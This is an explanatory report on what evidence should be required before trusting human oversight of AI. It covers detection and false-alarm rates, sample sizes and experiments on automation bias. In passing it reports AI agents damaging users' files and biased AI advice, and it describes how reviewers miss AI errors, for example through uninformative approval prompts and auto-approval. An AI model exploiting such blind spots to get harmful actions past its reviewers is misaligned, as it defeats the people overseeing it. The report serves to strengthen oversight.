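# What evidence should be required before trusting a human oversight mechanism

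## What it means to say that human oversight works

Human oversight of AI means that people watch what an AI system does and can correct, block or stop it to reduce harm. For example, a radiologist might check a program's reading of a head scan, or a programmer might approve each command before an AI agent (a system that carries out a task of many steps by itself) runs it on a laptop. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, and *Regulating AI* (2026) documents that US state committees in Georgia, New Jersey and Washington still recommend it. Companies that make commercial chatbots also rely on it. They warn that the system can make mistakes and advise users to check anything important, so much of the oversight falls to the user, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out.

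In this report, the reviewer is the person who does the checking, and a human oversight mechanism is the whole arrangement. These mechanisms differ in how closely the reviewer is involved in each decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the field's usual labels: a person "in the loop" approves every decision, a person "on the loop" monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and looks at aggregate results. Approving every decision gives the most control, but it is slow and turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Monitoring depends on alertness, which fades, and a reviewer who sees only aggregate results learns late that a particular person has been harmed.

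### A definition with a test in it

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to a sufficient degree. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that harms become less likely and less severe. The framework is based on the results of a week-long meeting at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in the summer of 2025, where researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law tried to agree on what oversight is. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) reports on that meeting.

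That test excludes much of the usual evidence. A job description, a training certificate and a working stop button may all be necessary, but none of them shows that harm has been reduced. The seminar's legal working group concluded that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgment, so measurement can establish how many errors a reviewer misses but not how many a hospital or a court should accept.

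Gaube and colleagues distinguish three forms of effective oversight, each more demanding than the one before:

- **Handover:** the person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence.
- **Error detection:** the person identifies inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it.
- **Synergy:** the person overrides the AI where it is wrong and trusts it where it is right, up to the point where the two together outperform either alone.

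Evidence that one form of oversight works doesn't show that another does. If a hospital shows that its radiologists can read head scans unaided whenever the software crashes, it has evidence about handover, but not about whether the same radiologists would spot a bleed that the software, running normally, had reported as absent. Handover also depends on somebody knowing when it is needed, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, warns against assuming that somebody will. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) says that automated systems often cannot assess the limits of their own capabilities, and that even high measured uncertainty leads to no handover unless designers have built in a mechanism for it.

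### The links that must all hold

A reviewer can prevent a harm only if the error is visible and the reviewer notices it, decides to act, has the authority to act, and acts in time. To say that oversight works is to claim that all five conditions are met.

Errors are invisible to reviewers more often than one might expect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports concerning AI agents and users' files, and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 31 cases the approval prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises any code in the script. In 80 cases users had switched on automatic approval because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Reviewers also cannot see an error if the output never reaches them, which is why *Beyond accuracy*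 (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, treats the routing of outputs as part of oversight. If only half of the harmful outputs reach a reviewer, and the reviewer catches 80% of those, the mechanism catches 40% of all harmful outputs.

Noticing depends on attention as well as skill. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.

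A reviewer who notices may still not act. The EDPS points to operators who hold back for fear of the consequences if the system later turns out to have been right. It also cites the police in Durham, England, whose officers kept the final say on custody but frequently followed a risk-assessment tool. (Frequent agreement is weak evidence on its own, I should add in fairness to the officers, because the tool may often have been correct.)

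Overseers may have authority only on paper. When the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm worked. Sterz and colleagues call controls like this "pseudo-options" and give the example of a stop button that doesn't work. Timing also matters, and it contributed to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. According to the EDPS, pilots with too little training and information hesitated or struggled to override software that pushed the nose down.

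*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is present but lacks the practical capacity to judge independently. Even modest weaknesses add up. If each of the five links holds 90% of the time, given that the ones before it held, the reviewer prevents only 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the harms. A test of a single link, such as whether radiologists notice bleeds on a screen in a quiet room, therefore gives at best an upper limit on the mechanism's success rate.

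### Ten thousand actions a day

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight with signal detection theory, the standard account of how people distinguish signal from noise. The analysis relies mainly on four quantities. The detection rate is the share of the AI's harmful or wrong outputs that the reviewer catches, and the miss rate is the share the reviewer misses, so the two sum to one. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Prevalence is the share of all reviewed outputs that are harmful or wrong.

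Take a company whose AI agents perform 10,000 actions a day, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its reviewers have a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, which sounds rather good. A day then looks like this:

| | Reviewers stop it | Reviewers let it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless actions | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |

The reviewers miss two harmful actions a day, or about 730 a year. The company can tolerate that many clumsy emails, but not that many deleted customer databases. Each day the reviewers also stop about 500 harmless actions and only 8 harmful ones, so fewer than 2% of their interventions are justified. That share is low because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to one, not because the reviewers are careless. Even 5% of the harmless actions is far more than 80% of the harmful ones.

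Security teams and doctors both face this problem. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a centre that monitors computer networks for intrusions, which received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts per day. Only 0.01% of them corresponded to true attacks, or between 2 and 13 a day, while another 27% were attempted attacks that failed. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) cites a coronavirus test that detects 80% of infections and has a false alarm rate of 2%. If 5 people in 10,000 are infected, only 2% of positive results are true. If prevalence rises to 1,000 in 10,000, nearly 82% of the same test's positive results are true. Hefter and colleagues gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight problems of this sort, and on each problem, most participants got the answer wrong.

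A detection rate quoted alone is also easy to inflate, because a reviewer who rejects everything detects 100% of errors. Signal detection theory deals with this by separating how well people tell bad outputs from good ones, their sensitivity, from how readily they object. Sensitivity, written d′, is

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into its position on the standard bell curve. For the company's reviewers d′ is 0.84 − (−1.64), or about 2.5. Now suppose a manager tells them to be more suspicious and their sensitivity stays where it was. They could reach a detection rate of 95%, but their false alarm rate would rise to 20%. One harmful action would pass every two days instead of two a day, and the reviewers would block about 2,000 harmless ones daily. They would be no better at telling good from bad. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*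 (2026) draws the practical consequence for anyone who designs a test: scoring only the errors caught rewards suspicion, so the test must include true but surprising statements and count how many of those people wrongly change.

All these rates are estimates, and three more terms describe how far to trust them. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method whose ranges would contain the true value in 95% of many repetitions of the same study. If reviewers catch 8 of 10 planted errors (known mistakes inserted to test them), the estimated catch rate is 80%, but the interval runs from about 44% to 97%. An effect size measures how large a difference is, often in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely individual scores spread. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists.

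Statistical power matters most when a study finds no significant effect. Hefter and colleagues planned for at least 30 people per group, which gave them 80% power to detect a difference of 0.65 standard deviations between physicians and students. They observed a difference of only about 0.2 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. If the true difference is that small, a study of this size would detect it roughly one time in four. So the result doesn't show that physicians and students are equally good at such problems. Similarly, a small oversight trial that finds no significant drop in performance doesn't show that reviewers are unaffected by bad AI advice.

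### Better than what?

The reviewers correctly stopped eight of the ten harmful actions that the AI alone would have let through, but this doesn't settle whether the company should have these reviewers. Checking 10,000 actions a day at half a minute each takes 83 hours, or a full working day for about ten people. Wrongly blocking 500 actions also harms people if those actions are, for example, benefit payments. A fixed rule that bars the agents from deleting anything outside their own folder might prevent as many of the ten harms at almost no cost. For some tasks, people working without the AI might cause fewer harms to begin with.

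Anyone who claims that oversight works therefore needs to state what they are comparing it with: the AI alone, the human alone, the two together, or some other safeguard. The choice can reverse the conclusion, because human–AI pairs often do worse than the better partner would alone. The Dagstuhl group on evaluation listed the AI system's performance with and without oversight among its metrics, which covers only the comparison with the AI alone. That comparison is probably the easiest for a developer to run, and it makes the reviewer look effective, because almost any reviewer catches some errors.

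### Green's survey of 41 policies

Policymakers have mostly not asked for such comparisons. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 documents from around the world that prescribe or give guidance on human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty, all enacted or proposed legislation, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and ten of those concern controversial risk scores used in American criminal justice and child welfare. Seven call for "meaningful" human input, but none of these defines it precisely.

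Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, the evidence doesn't support them. Green reads most research as suggesting that people cannot reliably do what the policies require. London police judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override risk scores, but typically to detain people whose scores favoured release. Second, the policies legitimise bad algorithms. Once a human is formally in charge, agencies and vendors can adopt a faulty tool with a clear conscience and blame the operator when it goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed sloppy investigative work rather than the software.

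Green's evidence has limits. Green searched for policies and studies without a systematic protocol, and most of the studies concern people using predictive scores, not people supervising agents. Green also cites a counterexample, an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Sterz and colleagues, who reviewed the literature two years later, call the results mixed and point to other cases in which operators caught automated mistakes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that much of the field still consists of controlled studies of artificial tasks or purely conceptual work. Even so, the policies assume that reviewers are effective, and a mixed record does not justify that assumption.

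Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify in writing that the algorithm is appropriate at all, and show empirically that people can oversee it and that this oversight improves decisions. The public or an elected body would then review and approve the report. Green argues that some uses, such as police facial recognition, would remain unjust even if oversight caught every error. For other uses, Green describes a sequence of tests. Laboratory experiments with laypeople would come first, to find where people and the algorithm work poorly together, followed by laboratory experiments with the practitioners who would use the tool. Monitoring would continue after adoption because behaviour can change over time. None of the surveyed policies required testing the human and algorithm together before deployment.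 Green's proposal does, but it does not specify how many people such an experiment should include or how many of the algorithm's errors they should face.

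## How many reviewers and how many errors a test needs

Suppose the company with the AI agents tests its reviewers by planting 30 harmful actions among the ordinary ones, and the reviewers catch all 30. Their true miss rate may still be above zero, because reviewers who miss one error in twenty would catch all 30 about one time in five. How much a perfect score proves depends on how many errors the test contained and how many different people judged them.

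### What a clean test rules out

If the true miss rate is p and the judgments are independent of each other, the chance of catching one error is 1 − p, and the chance of catching n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A miss rate of 20% would produce a clean run of 30 about once in 800 tests, so the company can dismiss it. A miss rate of 5% would produce a clean run in 21% of tests, so the company can't dismiss that. By convention, the line falls at the miss rate that would give a clean run only 5% of the time. This is the 95% upper limit:

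(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 30 errors the limit is 9.5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is close to 3/n once n is above about 30. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when teams new to keyhole surgery were reporting series of operations with no deaths, or even no complications. They credit the statistician Hanley, who published *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* in 1983.

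(Unlike the earlier interval for 8 catches out of 10, this limit is one-sided, since nobody worries that the miss rate might be too low. A two-sided 95% interval after 30 clean catches would reach 11.6%.)

If the reviewers miss one error, the limit becomes the miss rate at which one miss or none would have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

One miss in 30 raises the limit from 9.5% to 14.9%. The table shows how many errors a test must contain to lower the limit to a chosen level.

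| Upper limit on the miss rate | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The company has to choose its column before it sees the results. If it plans for 59 errors but adds 34 more to reach 93 after seeing one miss, reviewers with a true miss rate of 5% get a second chance, and their overall chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.5%.

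Which row applies depends on how serious the harm is. The agents take about 3,650 harmful actions a year, so reviewers who catch all 30 errors in a test could still miss nearly 350 a year. A 1% limit on the miss rate would allow about 36 misses, and a 0.1% limit three or four. The main reason for planting errors is that real ones take too long to collect. At a prevalence of 0.1%, reviewers must check about 299,000 actions to meet 299 harmful ones. That takes some 2,500 hours at half a minute each, and somebody else would have to establish which actions were harmful. The test also needs plenty of acceptable outputs, because the same arithmetic applies to false alarms.

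*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that deliberately cautious figures such as the upper limit may backfire when people use them in later decisions, and that it is better to combine the data openly with what was known beforehand. Suppose the company must choose between its reviewers, who caught 30 out of 30 errors, and an automatic filter that missed 150 out of 3,000. The filter has the lower upper limit (5.7% against 9.5%). But if the company started out thinking every miss rate equally likely, its best estimate is now about 3% for the reviewers and 5% for the filter, so choosing by upper limit would probably pick the worse one. To that extent, the objection seems right for choosing between safeguards. But when a company with something to sell makes a safety claim, the upper limit has the advantage that the company's own optimism can't lower it.

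### Why 1,000 judgments can be worth 169

So far we have assumed that judgments are independent, but real ones rarely are. A reviewer who is tired or inclined to trust the AI will tend to miss several errors, so 50 judgments by one person provide less information than one judgment each by 50 people. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the same reviewer's judgments are. It is 0 if two judgments by the same reviewer are no more alike than two by different reviewers, and 1 if each reviewer gets either everything right or everything wrong.

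When a reviewer judges m errors, each judgment is correlated with the m − 1 others. If a single judgment has variance σ², the variance of the total is mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², compared with mσ² for independent judgments. Dividing one by the other gives the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose 20 reviewers judge 50 errors each, and the correlation between judgments by the same reviewer is ρ = 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so their 1,000 judgments are equivalent to about 169 independent ones. If they catch every error, the upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 1.8%. Treating all 1,000 judgments as independent would incorrectly put it at 0.3%.

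An intraclass correlation of 0.1 is the lowest value that one study allowed for in its planning. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which clinicians each decided on treatment for four patient cases, three of them with AI advice. In planning for 250 participants, the researchers allowed for correlations between 0.1 and 0.4. Those values are for the quality of treatment decisions, which isn't quite the same as catching errors, but they give an idea of the range. The next table shows what 1,000 judgments are worth at 0.1 and at 0.4.

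| How the test obtains 1,000 judgments | Worth if ρ = 0.1 | Worth if ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 reviewers, 50 errors each | 169 | 49 |
| 250 reviewers, 4 errors each | 769 | 455 |
| 1,000 reviewers, 1 error each | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Showing each reviewer more errors doesn't make up for having too few reviewers. As m grows, the effective number of independent judgments approaches the number of reviewers divided by ρ, which is 200 for 20 reviewers and ρ = 0.1. Establishing a 1% limit takes 299 clean independent judgments, so on this approximation 20 reviewers couldn't establish it, however many errors each one reviewed. With 50 errors each, the test would need 36 reviewers.

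If no reviewer misses an error, the results contain no variation from which to estimate ρ, so the tester has to take a value from earlier studies with similar reviewers. A developer that assumes ρ = 0 instead gets the most favorable limit.

### Sampling reviewers and cases

The figure of 169 also assumes that each reviewer gets a different set of errors. If all 20 judge the same 50, their judgments are correlated in a second way, because some errors are harder than others for everybody. A test with a thousand reviewers and one easy error would give a precise detection rate for that error only.

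The uncertainty in an average detection rate therefore has separate parts for reviewers and for errors. With R reviewers who all judge the same C errors,

variance = (variance between reviewers)/R + (variance between errors)/C + (remaining variance)/(RC).

Adding reviewers (increasing R) does not reduce the second term. Suppose the average detection rate is 80%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across reviewers and 20 points across errors. A test with 20 reviewers each judging the same 50 errors then has a 95% margin of about ±7 points, while one with 200 reviewers each judging the same 5 errors has a margin of about ±18 points, although both contain 1,000 judgments. If those judgments were independent, the margin would be ±2.5 points.

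Radiologists have dealt with this problem for years through multi-reader multi-case studies, in which several doctors read the same set of scans. In *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (2023), Petrick, Chen and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration explain that the agency generally requires a test with end users when a clinician has to interact with a device or interpret its output. They also warn that different images from one patient are not independent. The same is presumably true of ten harmful actions that an AI agent takes in a single botched task.

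*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* describes a study in Singapore with 17 radiologists and 500 cases, half of them malignant. It cites advice from Hillis and Schartz to use at least four readers, and preferably more, if the results are to apply to other readers as well as other cases. That minimum is for specialists who share the same training and task, so it probably doesn't apply to a company's whole review staff.

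Some studies don't even reach that. *From routine full-spine radiographs to decision-oriented Risser stratification* compared three spine surgeons' readings of 50 radiographs with and without AI. For *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, researchers looked for automation bias by tracking how often readers agreed with the AI over three months. They assigned two readers to each AI application and calculated that each reader should interpret 180 chest X-rays. That many readings may be enough to detect a drift in those two people's habits, but two readers are too few to show how common such a drift is among a hospital's staff.

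Even studies with the right design often leave out numbers a later analyst needs. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) combined seven studies of radiologists looking for lung nodules on CT scans. The share of nodules they found was 1.39 times as high with AI assistance as without it (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.79). In all seven studies the same readers judged the same cases with and without AI, but none published the correlations within readers. Singh and colleagues conclude that their interval is probably too narrow.

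### Comparing two designs

An upper limit answers an absolute question: could the miss rate be higher than we can accept? Most experiments ask a relative one, such as whether reviewers catch more errors when the screen shows an explanation. A significance test for such a difference needs enough people to give it power. For two separate groups of equal size, a 5% significance threshold and 80% power, the number per group is approximately

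n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d² ≈ 15.7/d²,

where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the threshold and 0.84 from the power. The exact calculation adds one or two people:

| Difference d | Usual label | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | small | 394 |
| 0.5 | medium | 64 |
| 0.8 | large | 26 |

When d = 0.5, the average person in the better group does better than 69% of the other group. Halving the difference quadruples the number of people a test needs.

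Researchers must guess d before they run the experiment meant to measure it. Wang, Eiselmayer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Argus* that a small pilot study is a poor guide, since a large effect in a handful of people may be misleading. An average over many studies is a better starting point. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 effects from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the experiments that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.53 takes about 57 people per group, and detecting 0.35 takes about 130. The estimate of 57 may well be too low, because Vaccaro and colleagues also found that smaller experiments reported larger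 gains over people alone, a pattern that can arise from effect inflation.

Averages from other tasks still don't show which difference matters for safety. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), which reports an experiment on how people rely on AI advice, bases its required sample of 230 participants in four groups on its software's default "medium" effect. For oversight, it is more useful to base the sample size on the change in error rate that would matter. If a fall in the detection rate from 90% to 80% would be unacceptable, an experiment needs about 199 independent judgments per group to have 80% power to detect it. Distinguishing a 1% miss rate from a 0.5% miss rate with the same power takes about 4,700 per group. Both numbers rise if the judgments are clustered.

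As with the physicians and students, a non-significant result can hide a real difference. Suppose reviewers catch 45 of 50 errors with the old screen and 40 of 50 with a new one, all judgments being independent. The miss rate doubles in the sample, but the difference isn't statistically significant (p is about 0.16). The 95% interval for the change runs from 4 points fewer misses to 24 points more. The result could be due to chance, but the new screen could also be much worse, so the test doesn't justify reporting that it made no difference.

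Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022), in *Have I Got the Power?*, calculate that a study with 30 people per group has only about a 47.5% chance of detecting a medium difference. To show that a new design is no worse, the company should run a non-inferiority test, which means fixing in advance the largest loss it will tolerate, say 3 percentage points, and then showing that the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below that limit. Even this test only compares designs, so two screens can be equally good and both let through 40% of errors. Likewise, a highly significant improvement in detection from 50% to 65% still leaves 35% of errors undetected.

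### What a second reviewer adds

If one reviewer misses 10% of errors, a company may be tempted to add a second and claim that the pair misses 10% of 10%, or 1%. That calculation holds only if the two reviewers' misses are unrelated. For two reviewers with the same miss rate p, whose misses have a correlation of ρ, the share of errors that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

The first term is the joint miss rate for unrelated misses, and the second is the covariance between the two reviewers' misses. (This ρ describes two people judging the same error, whereas the one in the design effect described one person judging many.) With p = 0.1, the joint miss rate is 1% if ρ = 0, and 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, if ρ = 0.5. In the second case, the second reviewer catches only 45% of the errors the first one missed, despite catching 90% of errors overall.

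Reviewers' errors can be that highly correlated even if the reviewers don't copy each other. Suppose every reviewer misses 5% of harmful actions because they look harmless on the approval screen. A command can look harmless, for example, if the screen doesn't show its effect on the files. Each reviewer also independently misses about 5% of the rest. Each then misses about 10% overall, both miss about 5.3%, and the correlation is nearly 0.5. Ten more reviewers would barely help, because they would also miss the 5% that look harmless, so it would be better to improve the screen.

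A company that relies on two reviewers should therefore test them as a pair. Both must judge the same planted errors without seeing each other's verdicts, and the company should count the errors that both miss. Showing that the joint miss rate is below 1% takes the same 299 clean results as before, and the pair's verdicts on one error count as one result, not two. If either reviewer can block an action, adding the second also means that more harmless actions are blocked. Two independent reviewers who each wrongly reject 5% of harmless actions will together reject 9.75%, which for this company means about 970 blocked actions a day instead of 500.

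### The samples researchers have used

Most research on how people use computers has used far smaller samples than these. In *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, Caine (2016) reviewed everything published in 2014 at CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction. Among the 560 user studies that gave a sample size, the most common size was 12 people, the median was 18, and 70% of the studies had fewer than 30. Wang and colleagues mention "12 or more" as a rule of thumb in the field.

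If 12 reviewers each judge one error and all of them catch it, the upper limit on the miss rate is 22%. If each judges a different set of 50 errors and catches them all, the limit is about 3% with ρ = 0.1 and about 10% with ρ = 0.4. So 12 reviewers can be useful if each judges many errors and they don't differ much from each other.

They are much less useful for comparing two designs. *It makes you think* (2025) reports an experiment on AI-assisted work with 12 people per group. The experiment had only 47% power to detect a large difference, and the smallest difference it could detect with 80% power was 1.2 standard deviations. Having the same people use both designs increases power a lot, because each person serves as their own comparison. Caine calculates 49% power to detect a large effect in such a study with 17 people, but that looks too low. By the standard formula for paired measurements,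 49% is the power for an effect size of 0.5, and the power for a large effect, 0.8, is about 87%.

Caine also partly defends small studies. They can reveal the most obvious usability problems, new technologies often have to start with a few users, and there is no exact size at which a sample becomes large enough. About 44% of the studies were qualitative, so a power analysis (a calculation of the sample size needed to detect a given effect) wouldn't have applied to them. These are good reasons to publish small studies, but they don't justify basing a safety claim on one.

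Researchers have also rarely calculated the sample they needed. *SoK* (Ortloff, Tiefenau and Smith, 2023) cites a count from CHI 2018 in which only 5 of 519 experimental papers had used a power analysis for planning. *SoK* itself reviews 54 papers from 2010 to 2021 on how software developers and administrators handle security, of which about 9% contained a power analysis. These studies resemble tests of oversight more closely than most, since they involve skilled people who are expensive to recruit. *Small, Medium, Large?* (Ortloff, Martius and colleagues, 2025) found that only 20 of the quantitative studies in that review reported enough detail to assess their power. All 20 had too little power to detect small effects, and 11 had too little even for large ones.

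How often papers report a power analysis varies by field. Bartlett and colleagues found that 5 of 68 papers with human–robot experiments, from conferences in 2019 and 2020, reported one. Ortloff, Tiefenau and Smith cite a review that put the share above 60% for two leading medical journals, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They suggest that submission rules may be one reason, which would make low reporting rates fairly easy to fix.

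Many oversight designs rely on explainable AI to help the reviewer. Peters and Carman's *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* examined 220 user studies from January 2012 to July 2022. Of these, 88% gave no reason for their sample size, and 111 of the 126 purely quantitative studies reported no power analysis. Yet 150 of the 220 drew conclusions about people or users in general. Studies that justified their sample size tended to have larger samples.

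Newer evidence on human–AI work is mixed. *SPHERE* (2025) surveyed 39 papers that evaluate human–AI systems and found that only five had more than 30 participants. Collins (2025), in *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, describes reading hundreds of experimental papers and finding underpowered studies, almost no preregistration, and open data in fewer than 10%. This is one practitioner's impression, not a systematic count, but it fits the audits. Martius, Struck and colleagues (2026), in *PowerMeter*, write that power analysis is still rare at CHI, and their experiment suggests that telling researchers to do one won't be enough. They gave computer science students a study description that specified the test, the threshold and the power. Of the 29 students who used G*Power, a standard power-analysis program, only 14 entered everything correctly.

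Like the sepsis experiment, some other recent studies planned their sample sizes carefully. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that detecting a difference of 0.35 required 130 people per group, and that the target was set at 150 to allow for technical problems. For *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), researchers simulated their experiment in advance and arrived at 340 participants in four groups. In their second study, they had to exclude 209 of 551 people, and only 66 of the 209 came from the three groups with AI support. Such uneven losses can bias a comparison between the groups because the people who remain may no longer be alike, and recruiting replacements doesn't correct that imbalance.

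A large sample also can't make up for an unclear task. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024) reports an audit of 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39, the researchers drew conclusions about shortcomings in how people decided, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants a well-defined decision problem in at least one condition. In the other 29, some of the apparent mistakes may have been sensible choices by people who had to guess what the researchers wanted.

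## What laboratory experiments on checking AI have found

In most laboratory experiments on human oversight, researchers pick cases whose correct answers they know and show them to people along with advice from an AI, some of which they have made wrong on purpose. The wrong pieces of advice are planted errors, and the share that people follow is their miss rate. People who follow wrong advice despite evidence against it show automation bias, a term that also covers missing a problem because the system didn't flag it.

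### A wrong mark with a checklist beside it

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 teachers in Greece one piece of student work each, with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were right, so any teacher could work out the fair mark. Some teachers saw work with four right answers, which deserved an 8, and the others saw work with one, which deserved a 2, so the suggested mark was always either too harsh or too lenient. Each teacher was also randomly assigned to read that the suggestion came from a colleague or from an AI system.

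That random assignment lets the experiment show cause and effect. It made the "colleague" and "AI" groups alike on average in age (49.7 and 49.8 years), teaching experience (19.8 and 19.9 years) and everything nobody measured. The label was the only systematic difference between them, so if their marks differ by more than chance would produce, the label must be the reason.

The AI label led teachers to correct the harsh suggestion less. Their final marks were on average 1.38 points away from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had suggested the 5, and 1.58 points away if they thought an AI had, a difference of 0.20 points, or 14%. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimate a difference of 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22%.

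With the lenient suggestion, the averages were 1.93 and 1.81, and the difference wasn't significant. The data are too imprecise to support Goulas and colleagues' conclusion that teachers corrected lenient mistakes equally well under both labels. The interval for the difference, −0.63 to 0.41, includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

For oversight, the label probably matters less than how much of the error remained under both labels. The suggested mark was three points off, and after teachers reviewed it, the average mark was still between 1.4 and 1.9 points off, even though the answer was easy to see. Some of the remaining error may reflect ordinary marking habits, such as giving credit for effort. It is unclear how much, because the experiment had no group of teachers who marked the same work without a suggestion.

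The experiment also explains less about why teachers deferred than the researchers suggest. They attribute over half of the effect to how able and responsible teachers thought the AI was, but they asked about this after the teachers had seen the suggestion and given their marks, and they describe the result as only suggestive. It is also hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both scenarios. In an interview for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou called this gap between what teachers said and what they did the most surprising result. A survey showing that reviewers distrust an AI is therefore poor evidence that they will correct it.

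### When the AI gets worse

The teachers each saw one mistake, but a reviewer in real use sees a long run of outputs from a system whose quality may change, for example after a bad software update. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised trial of this situation, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI, and the researchers cut the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

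In the final block, every AI answer was wrong, so physicians could be right only by overriding the AI. Their 58% accuracy therefore means they missed about 42% of the errors. They were much worse at noticing that the system had broken down. Only 6 of 48 (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that it had got worse, and 18 (37.5%) said so when asked directly. Because the sample was small, the true share for the second figure could be anywhere from about a quarter to a half.

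Rejecting particular answers and recognising a malfunction are different abilities. A physician who overrides one odd classification protects one patient, but somebody has to see that the odd classifications form a pattern before they can report the system or switch it off. Most of these physicians did not report seeing a pattern, even when the AI was wrong every time.

The size of the fall in accuracy is harder to interpret. The AI got worse in the same order for every participant, so tiredness could have contributed. In the last block the researchers also mismatched the sounds and the images, which could have made the task harder. Neely adds that 38% of the participants were still in training and that the failure was far more abrupt than most failures in practice. But an abrupt failure should be easier to notice than a gradual one, so the abruptness probably made the physicians perform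 better than they would in practice.

### Professionals who knew the AI was biased

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested what happens when people already know about a fault in the AI. In both of the earlier experiments, they had to work out for themselves that it was wrong. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, twelve times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well.

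The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to three groups. One group worked without AI, one had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and one had a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favouring men and somewhat favouring Germans. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

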